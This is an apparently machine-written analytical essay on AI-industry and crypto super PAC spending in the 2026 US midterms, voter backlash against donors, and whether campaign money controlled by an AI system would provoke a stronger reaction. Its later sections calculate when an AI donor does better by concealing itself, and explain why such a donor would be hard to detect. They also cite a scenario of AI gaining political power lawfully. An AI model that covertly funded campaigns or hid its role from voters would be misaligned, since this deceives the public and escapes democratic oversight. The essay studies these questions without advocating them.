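Another Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV Profit, gives a total of $4.1 million for Graham. A little over $2 million of that came from American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Most of the rest seems to have come from Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to the network. Reports that leave out some of Building the Future's spending will give a lower total.

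Bloomberg puts Fairshake's spending at $166 million. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives $154.5 million for Fairshake and $170 million for crypto as a whole. She also puts the cost of three Fairshake defeats, including Ohio, at $58.6 million, which is less than the $64 million she gives for Ohio alone. The last two figures presumably cover different committees or periods.

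The two main AI networks had spent about $59 million directly on congressional races by late October, according to federal records. White's tracker, which Stan cites, counts $79 million from all AI super PACs in races for 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit reports at least $54 million from Leading the Future and, by the group's own count, more than $63 million from Public First Action, or $117 million together. This highest total probably includes state races, gifts to other committees and running costs, but it is still only about a quarter of what Musk spent.

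### What the win rates hide

Leading the Future had the better record of the two AI networks. By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of its 48 candidates (85 percent) won seats in Congress, and two of its races were still undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi. Ten of Public First Action's 17 candidates (59 percent) won.

As in the primaries, many of Leading the Future's candidates were likely to win anyway. White shows how much this can matter by sorting the races of Fairshake, whose spokesman had claimed 86 wins in 93 races, about 92 percent.

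| Fairshake's races, as White sorted them | Won | Races | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake's candidates won only slightly more than half of the competitive races. About half of its money supported losers, because competitive races cost more than safe ones.

Leading the Future's results were similar. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to WIRED reporting summarised by the Daily Caller News Foundation. They included Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican it had spent $590,428 to support. Fox News had described his district in April as reliably Republican. Laurie Buckhout, whose North Carolina primary Leading the Future had counted among its early successes, also lost in November.

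Public First Action took on harder races. It spent about $15 million on Alex Bores, who lost his Manhattan primary. The winners it backed include Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote major state AI laws and will sit in the House. Many of the winners Leading the Future backed have little record on AI, and some may not vote as the group hopes. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, wants "federal guardrails" for AI. A donor who wants legislation might well prefer two committed experts to a dozen allies whose votes are uncertain.

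### The retreat from contested races

Both AI networks mostly stayed out of competitive general-election races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, compared federal spending records with independent ratings of each race and found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to those races.

The 5 percent is a share of the networks' total spending, including $50.7 million in the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First Action $1.1 million, according to HR NEWS (2026). Five percent of the $59.2 million total is about $3 million, or roughly a third of the general-election money. So the figure is low mainly because the networks spent six-sevenths of their money on primaries, and only partly because they then chose safe seats.

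It is also a little out of date. Leading the Future's contested spending was mostly for Graham, and support for her reached $4.8 million by the end. If about $2.5 million of that came too late for Sledge's analysis, or from a committee he did not include, adding it would raise the share to about 9 percent, which is still very little for a network that had modelled itself on Fairshake.

Leading the Future reported $34 million in hand across its network before the election and finished with just over $20 million, so lack of money was not the reason.

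Outside observers, rather than the networks' strategists, claim that voters' hostility drove the networks away. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* reports that Jeff Hauser, who runs an organisation opposed to corporate influence in politics, told MarketWatch that Leading the Future had meant to copy Fairshake but that candidates no longer wanted its support. Both men campaign against this kind of spending, so they have an interest in that explanation.

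Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) notes that Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports a different explanation from the network. It considered money more effective in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and shape their approach to AI policy.

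That reason is plausible, because most people vote for their party in a general election, so advertising can win fewer votes. It would also explain why Public First Action stayed away, even though it wants the stricter rules that voters say they want. Voter hostility to deregulation cannot explain both retreats, although hostility to all AI money could.

But the network's explanation doesn't account for Graham, since Leading the Future spent heavily on her general election once her seat was in danger. It may have avoided other contested races because it expected to lose votes there, or because it wanted friends in both parties and didn't want to help decide which one controlled Congress.

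If fear of voters did keep AI-industry money out, then public opinion limited that money without any candidate losing a vote, and the effect would not show up in election results. Similarly, in economists' models, a donor who expects a bad reaction holds back.

Some of the pressure on the network came from people other than voters. Many OpenAI employees objected after the campaign against Bores, and the company's Greg Brockman then withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. An AI company depends on a small number of skilled employees who could leave for a competitor, so these employees may have more power over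 an executive's political spending than the same number of voters would.

### What voters told the exit polls about AI

In the NBC exit poll, as NDTV Profit describes it, two in three voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were "a major factor for over half of voters" but "not the most crucial issue". The Daily Caller News Foundation puts the share at 56 percent, counting voters who called AI and data centres either "crucial" or "a major factor".

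That share is compatible with the survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, because the questions were different. A voter can call inflation, the war, health care and data centres all major factors in the same vote, but she has to choose between them when she ranks issues. The 56 percent therefore shows that AI had become a real concern for many people, but not that it decided their votes.

CBS also found that large majorities opposed having a data centre built in their community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

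Ballot measures let opponents of data centres vote against them without voting against their own party. By Stan's count, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. The Montana vote on corporate money fits the same pattern.

None of these results concerns donors. A voter who dislikes data centres might have rejected Graham for supporting them, whether or not Leading the Future had spent anything. Andrews's nickname for her was an attack on a policy at least as much as on a donor. Brown and Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, also campaigned on data centres. The exit polls support the view that an AI-friendly position had become a disadvantage for candidates, but they do not show how many voters knew about AI companies' election spending, or what those who knew thought of it.

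### A bad year for Republicans

Republicans lost the 2026 midterms, a result that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called an "extinction-level event". The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about rising prices and the war in Iran. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (PBS News, 2026) reports a survey of voters in all 50 states, most of whom appeared "exhausted and exasperated" by Trump. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the economic issues that had helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party in 2026.

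Graham got 46.5 percent of the vote. If everyone else voted for Andrews, Graham lost by 7 points, which is 25 points worse than Trump's margin in 2024. If other candidates took some votes, the swing was smaller, but still more than 18 points, because Trump won by 18 and Graham lost.

A reaction to $4.8 million of late spending could explain only a small part of that. If, to use invented numbers, a quarter of voters had learned about the AI money and Graham's support among them had fallen by 10 points on average, she would have lost 2.5 points overall. Without that loss she would have had 49 percent, which still might not have been enough. The timing also fits the other explanation better, because the network spent the money to rescue her when her once-safe seat had begun to look endangered.

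Republicans with other kinds of donors lost too. The Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports Republicans generally, spent more than $558 million, and its candidates lost all five of the races on which it spent the most. In Wisconsin, the super PAC of Richard Uihlein, a longstanding Republican donor, spent $12.7 million on Tom Tiffany's campaign for governor. When Tiffany lost, the super PAC blamed the war, fuel prices and low turnout among Christian voters. Technology donors may also have spent money on some of these races, so the comparison isn't clean.

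Candidates' party also predicted the AI networks' results better than the networks' policies did. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans supported by either network lost. Several of Public First Action's Republicans lost and its Democrats did better, although its position on AI was popular. Leading the Future's position was unpopular, but the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom it had supported with more than $300,000 in the primaries, kept his seat.

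Crypto money did much better in primaries than in the general election, whereas the experiments on party labels suggest that a disliked donor does most damage in primaries. White counts $48.5 million of crypto money in competitive primaries and run-offs, of which $30.8 million, or 64 percent, supported winners. In Fairshake's four competitive general-election races, $13.5 million went to the winning side and $58.6 million to the losing side, a success rate of only 19 percent. A national swing against Republicans would produce this pattern, but a backlash could do so only if far more people knew about the money in November than in the primaries.

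Crypto's primary defeats are more informative, because the swing against Republicans cannot explain why one Democrat beat another. Crypto super PACs spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, and she won. They also failed to stop La Shawn Ford in Illinois and Oliver Gilbert in Florida. White wrote at the time that these results might be early signs of a backlash or might only mean that the super PACs had opposed strong candidates. She thinks November gave "a clearer answer", but the new evidence comes mostly from Republicans' defeats, which the swing explains at least as well.

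Representative Jimmy Gomez of California is a Democrat, so a Democratic wave cannot easily explain his defeat either. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes the AI industry's political influence, spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. It may have succeeded by making his links to the industry an issue. But given how much the group spent, the result is equally good evidence that outside money can still defeat an incumbent.

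Voters did not punish every rich donor either. Michael Bloomberg gave $116 million to support Democrats. The Senate Majority PAC, the Senate Leadership Fund's Democratic counterpart, spent $333 million, some of it from donors it did not have to name. Talarico's campaign greatly outspent Paxton's, relying on small donations from across the country. Some of those donors may have been angry about Musk, but Talarico was already raising huge sums before the primary, so Musk can't be responsible for all the donations.

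### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test for a backlash by comparing Republicans who had a prominent donor with similar Republicans who did not. Donors often give to candidates in trouble, so a better test would measure how each candidate's support changed from polls taken before the money arrived. Adding a third group of candidates, whose donors gave as much but were known to few voters, would separate the effect of the spending from that of the publicity.

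The figures here are invented:

| Republican candidates | Support before the money | Share of the vote | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large outside donor | 49% | 46% | −3 |
| A large donor whom few voters knew | 49% | 47% | −2 |
| A large donor whom most voters knew | 49% | 45% | −4 |

In this example, every candidate loses 3 points to the national swing. The advertising adds 1 point, and publicity about the donor takes away 2. The well-known donor's money therefore hurts his candidate by 1 point, but the candidate would have lost even without it.

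The 2026 results offer few good comparisons of this kind. Comparing Paxton's vote share with those of other Republicans on the Texas ballot, as was done for Brad Schimel in Wisconsin, is less useful because Musk supported Texas Republicans generally and almost all of their statewide candidates lost. In Ohio, the obvious comparison for Brown's opponent, Jon Husted, is Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor. But Ramaswamy is a billionaire himself and was backed by $30 million from the investor Jeff Yass and millions more from Musk.

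Chance could also hide a backlash. If local factors typically move a candidate's result 4 points above or below the average, comparing 10 races with 10 others gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is too large to detect a 1-point backlash. Researchers would need about 130 races in each group for a 1-point difference to be twice the standard error. A midterm has far fewer contested races than that, and very few of them have a donor as famous as Musk.

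An experiment during a real campaign would be more practical. Researchers could send a random half of the households in a district a short, accurate list of who was paying for the advertising, then compare the two halves' turnout and vote choices. The national swing would affect both halves equally. The experiment would measure the source penalty and at least some of the counter-mobilisation among ordinary voters, but not the effect of months of speeches about a billionaire.

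### Where the donors' side won

In Florida, Byron Donalds won the governorship despite the national swing. The AI-funded group Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him, and the investor Ken Griffin gave $15 million. The AI money did not prevent him from winning, but its donors may not get what they wanted. NDTV Profit reports that Donalds ended up supporting state AI regulations that they oppose.

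In Nebraska, Fairshake spent more on the Senate race than any other outside group. It backed the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts, who beat the independent Dan Osborn. White counts this as Fairshake's only win in a competitive general election, though Bloomberg describes the victory as easy.

AI-industry donors may still be able to block federal laws. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop a bill. But the network also wants a federal law to override the states' rules, and its opponents can block that in the same way. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. If he is right, the network's money now deters members much less, even those who never faced its advertisements.

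California's Proposition 40 is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that open spending by the very rich backfires. It would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth to pay for health care. Opponents, including the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, raised more than $375 million and outspent supporters by 250 to 1. The donors were protecting their own fortunes, and the measure had no party label that might have led voters to excuse them. Yet the tax appeared to be failing on election night.

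The measure might have failed anyway, so the result does not prove that the money worked. Opponents of a ballot measure have an easier task than its supporters, because they only have to make voters doubtful enough to leave the law as it is. Pacific Gas & Electric had the harder task in 2010, when it asked California voters to change the law through its own measure and lost. The supporters of the tax also had little chance to make the donors an issue. If the billionaires spent most of what they raised, a ratio of 250 to 1 left supporters with about $1.5 million to reach voters in the country's most populous state.

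## Would money controlled by an AI system meet a stronger backlash?

No election has tested how voters would react to a campaign openly funded with money controlled by an AI system. In the 2026 races, people decided how to spend the money, even when their fortunes came from AI. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from polls and experiments on campaigns that use AI, experiments on AI-written messages, and surveys on whether an AI system should own anything.

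### Tool, author and paymaster

An AI system can have several roles in a campaign, and a voter who objects to one may not mind another. Suppose a candidate's staff use an image generator to put her in a photograph with factory workers. The AI is a tool, and people who dislike the result will blame her or her staff for faking a picture. If a chatbot writes the argument for her tax plan, the AI is an author. Voters may then trust the argument less without thinking worse of her.

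An AI system that manages a fund could decide to spend $5 million on a candidate's advertisements. People might have written and filmed every advertisement, so nothing in them would look artificial. Voters would instead worry about what the system is trying to get from the candidate and whether she will feel obliged to provide it.

In the net-change formula, distrust of an AI author mainly reduces *g*, the gain from advertising. Objections to an AI tool or an AI paymaster add to *p*, the average drop in the candidate's support among people who find out. Almost all the research is about tools and authors, so we can't assume its findings apply to paymasters.

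### What candidates lose by using AI

In May 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 American adults how they would react if they discovered that a campaign had used AI to write its website, advertising or canvassing scripts. According to Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 44.7 percent said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 11.0 percent said more likely, and 44.3 percent said it would make no difference. Like the polls on donors, this one does not measure how many votes the candidate would lose.

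The 44.7 percent is well below the three-quarters of voters who told Data for Progress that money from AI companies' super PACs would count against a candidate. People may mind AI companies as donors more than they mind AI as a writing aid. But the two polls had different samples and sponsors, which could explain part of the gap.

Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested how people react to AI labels on political ads. The experiment had about a thousand participants, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Scott Brennen, who led the work, described it in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants saw two ads for invented candidates for county commission. Some ads carried the label Florida requires, which mentions generative AI, some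 carried Michigan's, which calls the video "manipulated" but doesn't mention AI, and some had no label.

The labels lowered people's ratings of candidates who used AI, but only slightly, partly because many viewers didn't notice the labels. The drop came from people rating candidates of their own party or with no stated party. They already rated the other party's candidates so low that those ratings had little room to fall further. Brennen pointed out that campaigns advertise to get their own supporters to vote and donate, so a small loss of enthusiasm among them could matter more than its size suggests.

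The penalty was clearest for attack advertisements, where a label significantly lowered people's ratings of the attacker but did not change their ratings of the candidate under attack. As in the experiments on donors' names, though, the comparison was with another version of the attack rather than with no attack.

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants found a similar penalty with a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. One version used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions, and the other used no AI. Viewers recorded their reactions as they watched, and their approval fell sharply when a disclaimer appeared stating that AI had manipulated or generated the advertisement, even in the version made without AI. The association has an interest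 in this result because its members would have to use the labels, but the NYU experiment also found a penalty.

Most of these labels warn viewers that what they are seeing may be fake. News that an AI system had paid for an honest advertisement would not include that warning, so the penalty may be much larger or smaller. The experiments do show that people can hold AI's involvement against the candidate as well as the advertisement. Similarly, in 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, summarised in *LLM or Human?* (2026), people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI, because the use seemed less legitimate.

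### When AI writes the message

Labels that name AI as the author have had much less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and others were not told who wrote it.

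The messages raised support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference, although about 95 percent of participants who saw the AI label believed it. The AI label could still have reduced the effect by up to about 2 points compared with no label, or 3 points compared with a human expert label. Older people, however, responded less well to an AI author than to a human one.

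The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, so that the messages could persuade them. They also called the AI an "expert", a more flattering label than an opponent would use. An advertisement about abortion labelled as coming from "a computer program" might be less persuasive.

Two years later, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot behaved in the same way for everyone, but participants learned different things about it:

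| What participants saw | Average change in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | +12.6 points |
| A prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated | +13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's instructions to argue for the policy and hide its aim | +6.3 points |

People learned nothing new from the label alone, since at least 98 percent in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The instructions were new information, and showing them to people cut the chatbot's effect by about half. People who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against the campaign.

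Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an AI donor, because the penalty extended to the organisation behind the message. Participants reacted to what the campaign was trying to do rather than to its use of AI. An AI donor might therefore provoke a backlash if it hid its aims, but much less of one if its aims were public and harmless. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered, though, because participants saw the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal together.

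Two findings from the experiment count against a severe backlash. The chatbot still moved opinion by 6 points after people had read its instructions, and anger stayed close to the bottom of the scale in every group. People who mildly disapprove of a campaign may rate it lower, but they are unlikely to volunteer for its opponent, so these findings give little reason to expect many people to mobilise against it.

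Other research is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when the label named AI rather than a human expert, and another in which this effect was minimal. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels made content seem less accurate but hardly changed people's support for policies, which suggests that voters can think less of an argument and still be persuaded by it.

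Warnings may work better than labels. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people, in which those given short warnings changed their views by about 2 points less on a 100-point scale. A rival campaign could issue such warnings itself.

### Why voters might resent an AI donor more than a billionaire

Many people distrust AI before they hear about any donation. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports a May 2026 Siena University/New York Times poll in which 16 percent of registered voters called AI mostly good and 35 percent called it mostly bad. The largest group, 45 percent, called it neither, so more voters would start out ambivalent about an AI donor than opposed to one.

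An AI system also lacks the standing that other donors can claim. A billionaire is a citizen who can vote and must live under the laws his candidate passes, and a nurses' union represents its members, but an AI system has no vote and no members. A voter might conclude that it should have no part in an election, even if it backed a policy she liked.

Voters might also struggle to tell what the money was meant to achieve. They can make a good guess when a tobacco company donates, but an AI system's spending could serve its owner, its developer or a goal that nobody chose, and a cautious voter might assume the worst. In the Verasight poll, 62.7 percent agreed that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations. These people might well see AI-held money as a company's money in disguise, in which case it would be even less popular than money from the AI industry.

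An AI donor would be an outsider in every district, and the Oxford experiment suggests that voters mind outside donors even when they know the candidates' parties. The AI might also have no clear tie to either party, so neither side's voters would have a reason to excuse it.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews research in which people trusted news outlets less if AI generated the outlets' content, particularly if the outlets covered politics. People were also less willing to accept advertisements from these outlets.

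The most direct evidence comes from surveys on legal rights. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima, Kim and colleagues asked 1,270 Americans online about 11 rights that future AI systems and robots might have. Participants rejected the right to hold assets and the right to life more firmly than any other. They favoured only the right to protection from cruel treatment.

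That opposition weakened among participants who spent a minute or two reading about non-human entities that already have legal rights, such as corporations and a river in New Zealand. Their average view of AI systems holding assets rose by about 0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Across the whole sample, though, no right went from average disagreement to average agreement. The survey is also from 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, and a right to own money differs from a right to spend it on elections.

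*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is more relevant to political spending. It reports answers from 340 members of the public about AI systems assumed to have experiences of their own. About 48 percent opposed giving such systems some civil and political rights, 36 percent were in favour, and 77 percent thought the systems should be accountable for their actions. People seem much more willing to hold an AI system accountable than to give it a say in politics.

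### Can an AI system own the money?

Under current law, AI systems generally cannot own money. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that they count as tools, products or services, not as legal persons that can hold assets. An AI system that chooses which candidates to fund must therefore use money that legally belongs to someone else. The article also asks whether AI systems with property could together hold enough to affect political outcomes.

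Salib and Goldstein (2026) nevertheless argue that letting AI systems make contracts and hold property, as corporations do, would make catastrophe less likely. They fear that without these rights, humans and AI systems could each conclude that their best strategy is to disempower the other.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and make contracts in its own name. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate that investigators could use to trace the action to the human owners. People dealing with the A-corp would ordinarily see the certificate but not the owners' names.

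The owners might let the AI managers use some of the company's assets for the managers' own goals, as a kind of salary. If a manager spent its share on an election, that would be AI-held money in the fullest sense. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations whose members govern them through software, which is a partial precedent.

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps could grow into an oligarchy. They reply that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that humans would still have the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. But they do not discuss whether A-corps could spend money on those elections. American corporations may buy unlimited election advertising, and an A-corp would be a legal entity much like them. Voters are a reliable safeguard only if the A-corps' advertising does not win them over, so the reply partly depends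 on whether there would be a backlash.

Several writers expect public resistance, but they offer opinions rather than data. An opinion piece from the Future of Life Institute says that an AI system with its own assets could compensate anyone it harmed, but that many people would be uncomfortable with it owning them. The piece leaves open whether AI systems should be able to make political contributions. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) predicts that legal personhood for AI will be politically controversial. Even *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post in favour of legal rights, concedes the public would probably dislike the idea at first.

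This resistance could become law before any AI donor appears. Montana's 2026 initiative against election spending by "artificial persons" would presumably cover an A-corp. If such laws survive in court, legislators could find it easier to ban AI-held money from elections than to limit spending from private fortunes. An A-corp's human owner might then take a dividend and donate it as the AI system recommended.

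### Why the reaction might be mild

Most partisans in Tomz and Weeks's experiments stuck with their candidate out of party loyalty, even after she had sought a foreign government's help. Voters may find an AI donor no more alien than a foreign government, and accepting the AI's help might even be lawful.

Attitudes to AI do not yet divide clearly by party. In the Siena poll, Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans, but in the survey by Lima and colleagues, liberals were more open to AI rights than conservatives. If one party began to benefit from AI-held money, its voters might become more tolerant of such money.

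The candidate could probably also say that a human or a company made the donation. Suppose an AI system draws up a list of 20 candidates to fund and a trustee approves it in five minutes. An opponent of one candidate on the list calls this AI-held money, and the candidate calls it a donation from a trust that took advice. Both descriptions are fair. Unless the opponent could find out how carefully the trustee had read the list, voters would probably give the candidate the benefit of the doubt.

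The backlash would also be weaker if the money supported a popular cause. A voter who wants a new hospital is unlikely to oppose a hospital bond because an AI system paid for the leaflets. In the Oxford experiment, donors mattered little to most ballot choices. Some voters may prefer an AI donor to a company if they believe the AI has no profits to protect.

An AI donor might have human sympathisers. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reports a nationally representative survey in which a fifth of American adults in 2023 thought some AI systems were already sentient. Thirty-eight percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, although 63 percent wanted to ban AI that is smarter than humans.

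Opinion could also shift as AI becomes more useful. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that people may come to depend on AI at work and at home, and may support its development because of medical breakthroughs or AI companions. It adds that lost jobs and criminal misuse could push opinion the other way. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), voters welcome AI influence, and politicians all but promise to follow their AI advisers, which are better than humans at debating policy and avoiding scandals. The scenario is a story rather than a forecast, but it shows how AI could gain power lawfully, mainly because voters approve.

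### An open campaign and a concealed one

The first campaign with an openly acknowledged AI donor would be a big news story, and far more voters would hear about that donor than about an ordinary one. The campaign could therefore suffer a stronger backlash even if voters disliked the AI system no more than they dislike a billionaire. The figures below are invented and describe a primary in which advertising gains the candidate 1.5 points.

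| Donor | Share who learn the source | Average drop among them | Counter-mobilisation | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaire, open | 9% | 10 points | 0 | +0.6 |
| AI system, open | 50% | 10 points | 0 | −3.5 |
| AI system, open, for a popular cause | 50% | 2 points | 0 | +0.5 |
| AI system, concealed and never exposed | 1% | 10 points | 0 | +1.4 |
| AI system, concealed and then exposed | 60% | 15 points | 1 point | −8.5 |

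The open AI donor does worse than the billionaire here only because more people have heard of it. If half of voters know about it, its money still helps as long as the average drop stays below 3 points. The disadvantage might also fade, because the fiftieth AI donor would attract less press coverage than the first. If only 9 percent of voters noticed, its candidate would gain 0.6 points, the same as the billionaire's candidate.

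In a general election, the gain from advertising and the average drop might both be a sixth as large. The candidate openly backed by the AI donor would then still lose about 0.6 points.

Whether concealing the donor makes sense depends on the chance of exposure. Concealment is better than spending openly if that chance is below about half, because spending openly does so badly. But it is better than spending nothing only if the chance is below about 14 percent, so whoever controlled the money would have to be fairly confident of keeping the secret.

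Campaigns rarely admit to using AI as a tool, which might justify that confidence. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected text and images from the websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. Their software detected AI in about 900 of more than 12,000 samples of website text (7.5 percent), but they found only one website that said it contained AI content.

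The researchers also checked 505 posts on X with apparently AI-generated images and found no disclosure on any of them. This result is less reliable, because in a test on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, the detector seems to have wrongly flagged about one in ten of the images that weren't. Many of the 505 posts may therefore have needed no label. Most state laws also require labels only on deceptive content, so leaving out the disclosure was probably legal in many cases.

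Campaigns have good reason to keep quiet about using AI. In a survey cited by FiftyPlusOne, 59 percent of political consultants said they used AI at work at least weekly, while 73.7 percent of the public told Verasight that campaigns should always disclose AI-written messages. For *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, researchers at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics asked for examples of AI in campaigns and got very few from consultants. The researchers suspected that the consultants were wary of voters' disapproval.

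An AI donor would be harder to detect than an AI tool. Software can look for signs of AI in a picture or a paragraph, but an advertisement contains no trace of who decided to pay for it. Financial records are not conclusive either. Gueorguieva and colleagues detected no AI content from 48 percent of 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools. An opponent who wanted to expose an AI donor would probably need internal documents or an employee willing to talk.

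### What a voter backlash cannot reach

A company can lobby the officials who are drafting a rule without winning anybody's vote, and many of those officials never stand for election. Voters could punish the politician who appointed an official, but only if they heard about the meeting and still cared about it at the next election, when it would compete with prices, health care and other issues. Culpepper's work on business power suggests that companies do best on technical questions that few voters follow. An AI-run company could hire lobbyists too, or its human owner could hire them on its behalf.

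In safe seats, a backlash can cost a candidate votes without changing the result. A candidate who expects 65 percent of the vote can lose 10 points over a donor and still win comfortably. She is more vulnerable in the primary, but an incumbent often has no serious challenger with the money to make the donor an issue. A donor who wants allies in Congress can therefore back candidates in such districts at little risk, as Leading the Future often did in 2026.

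Officials may also need AI firms for reasons unrelated to campaigns. A state might rely on a company's data centre for tax revenue and on the same company's software to process unemployment claims. Voters who resent the company's donations could replace the governor, but her successor would face the same budget and use the same software. *The Closing Window* argues that the most visible drawbacks of restraining AI will grow as it becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life. A company in that position could stop donating and still expect access to the governor.
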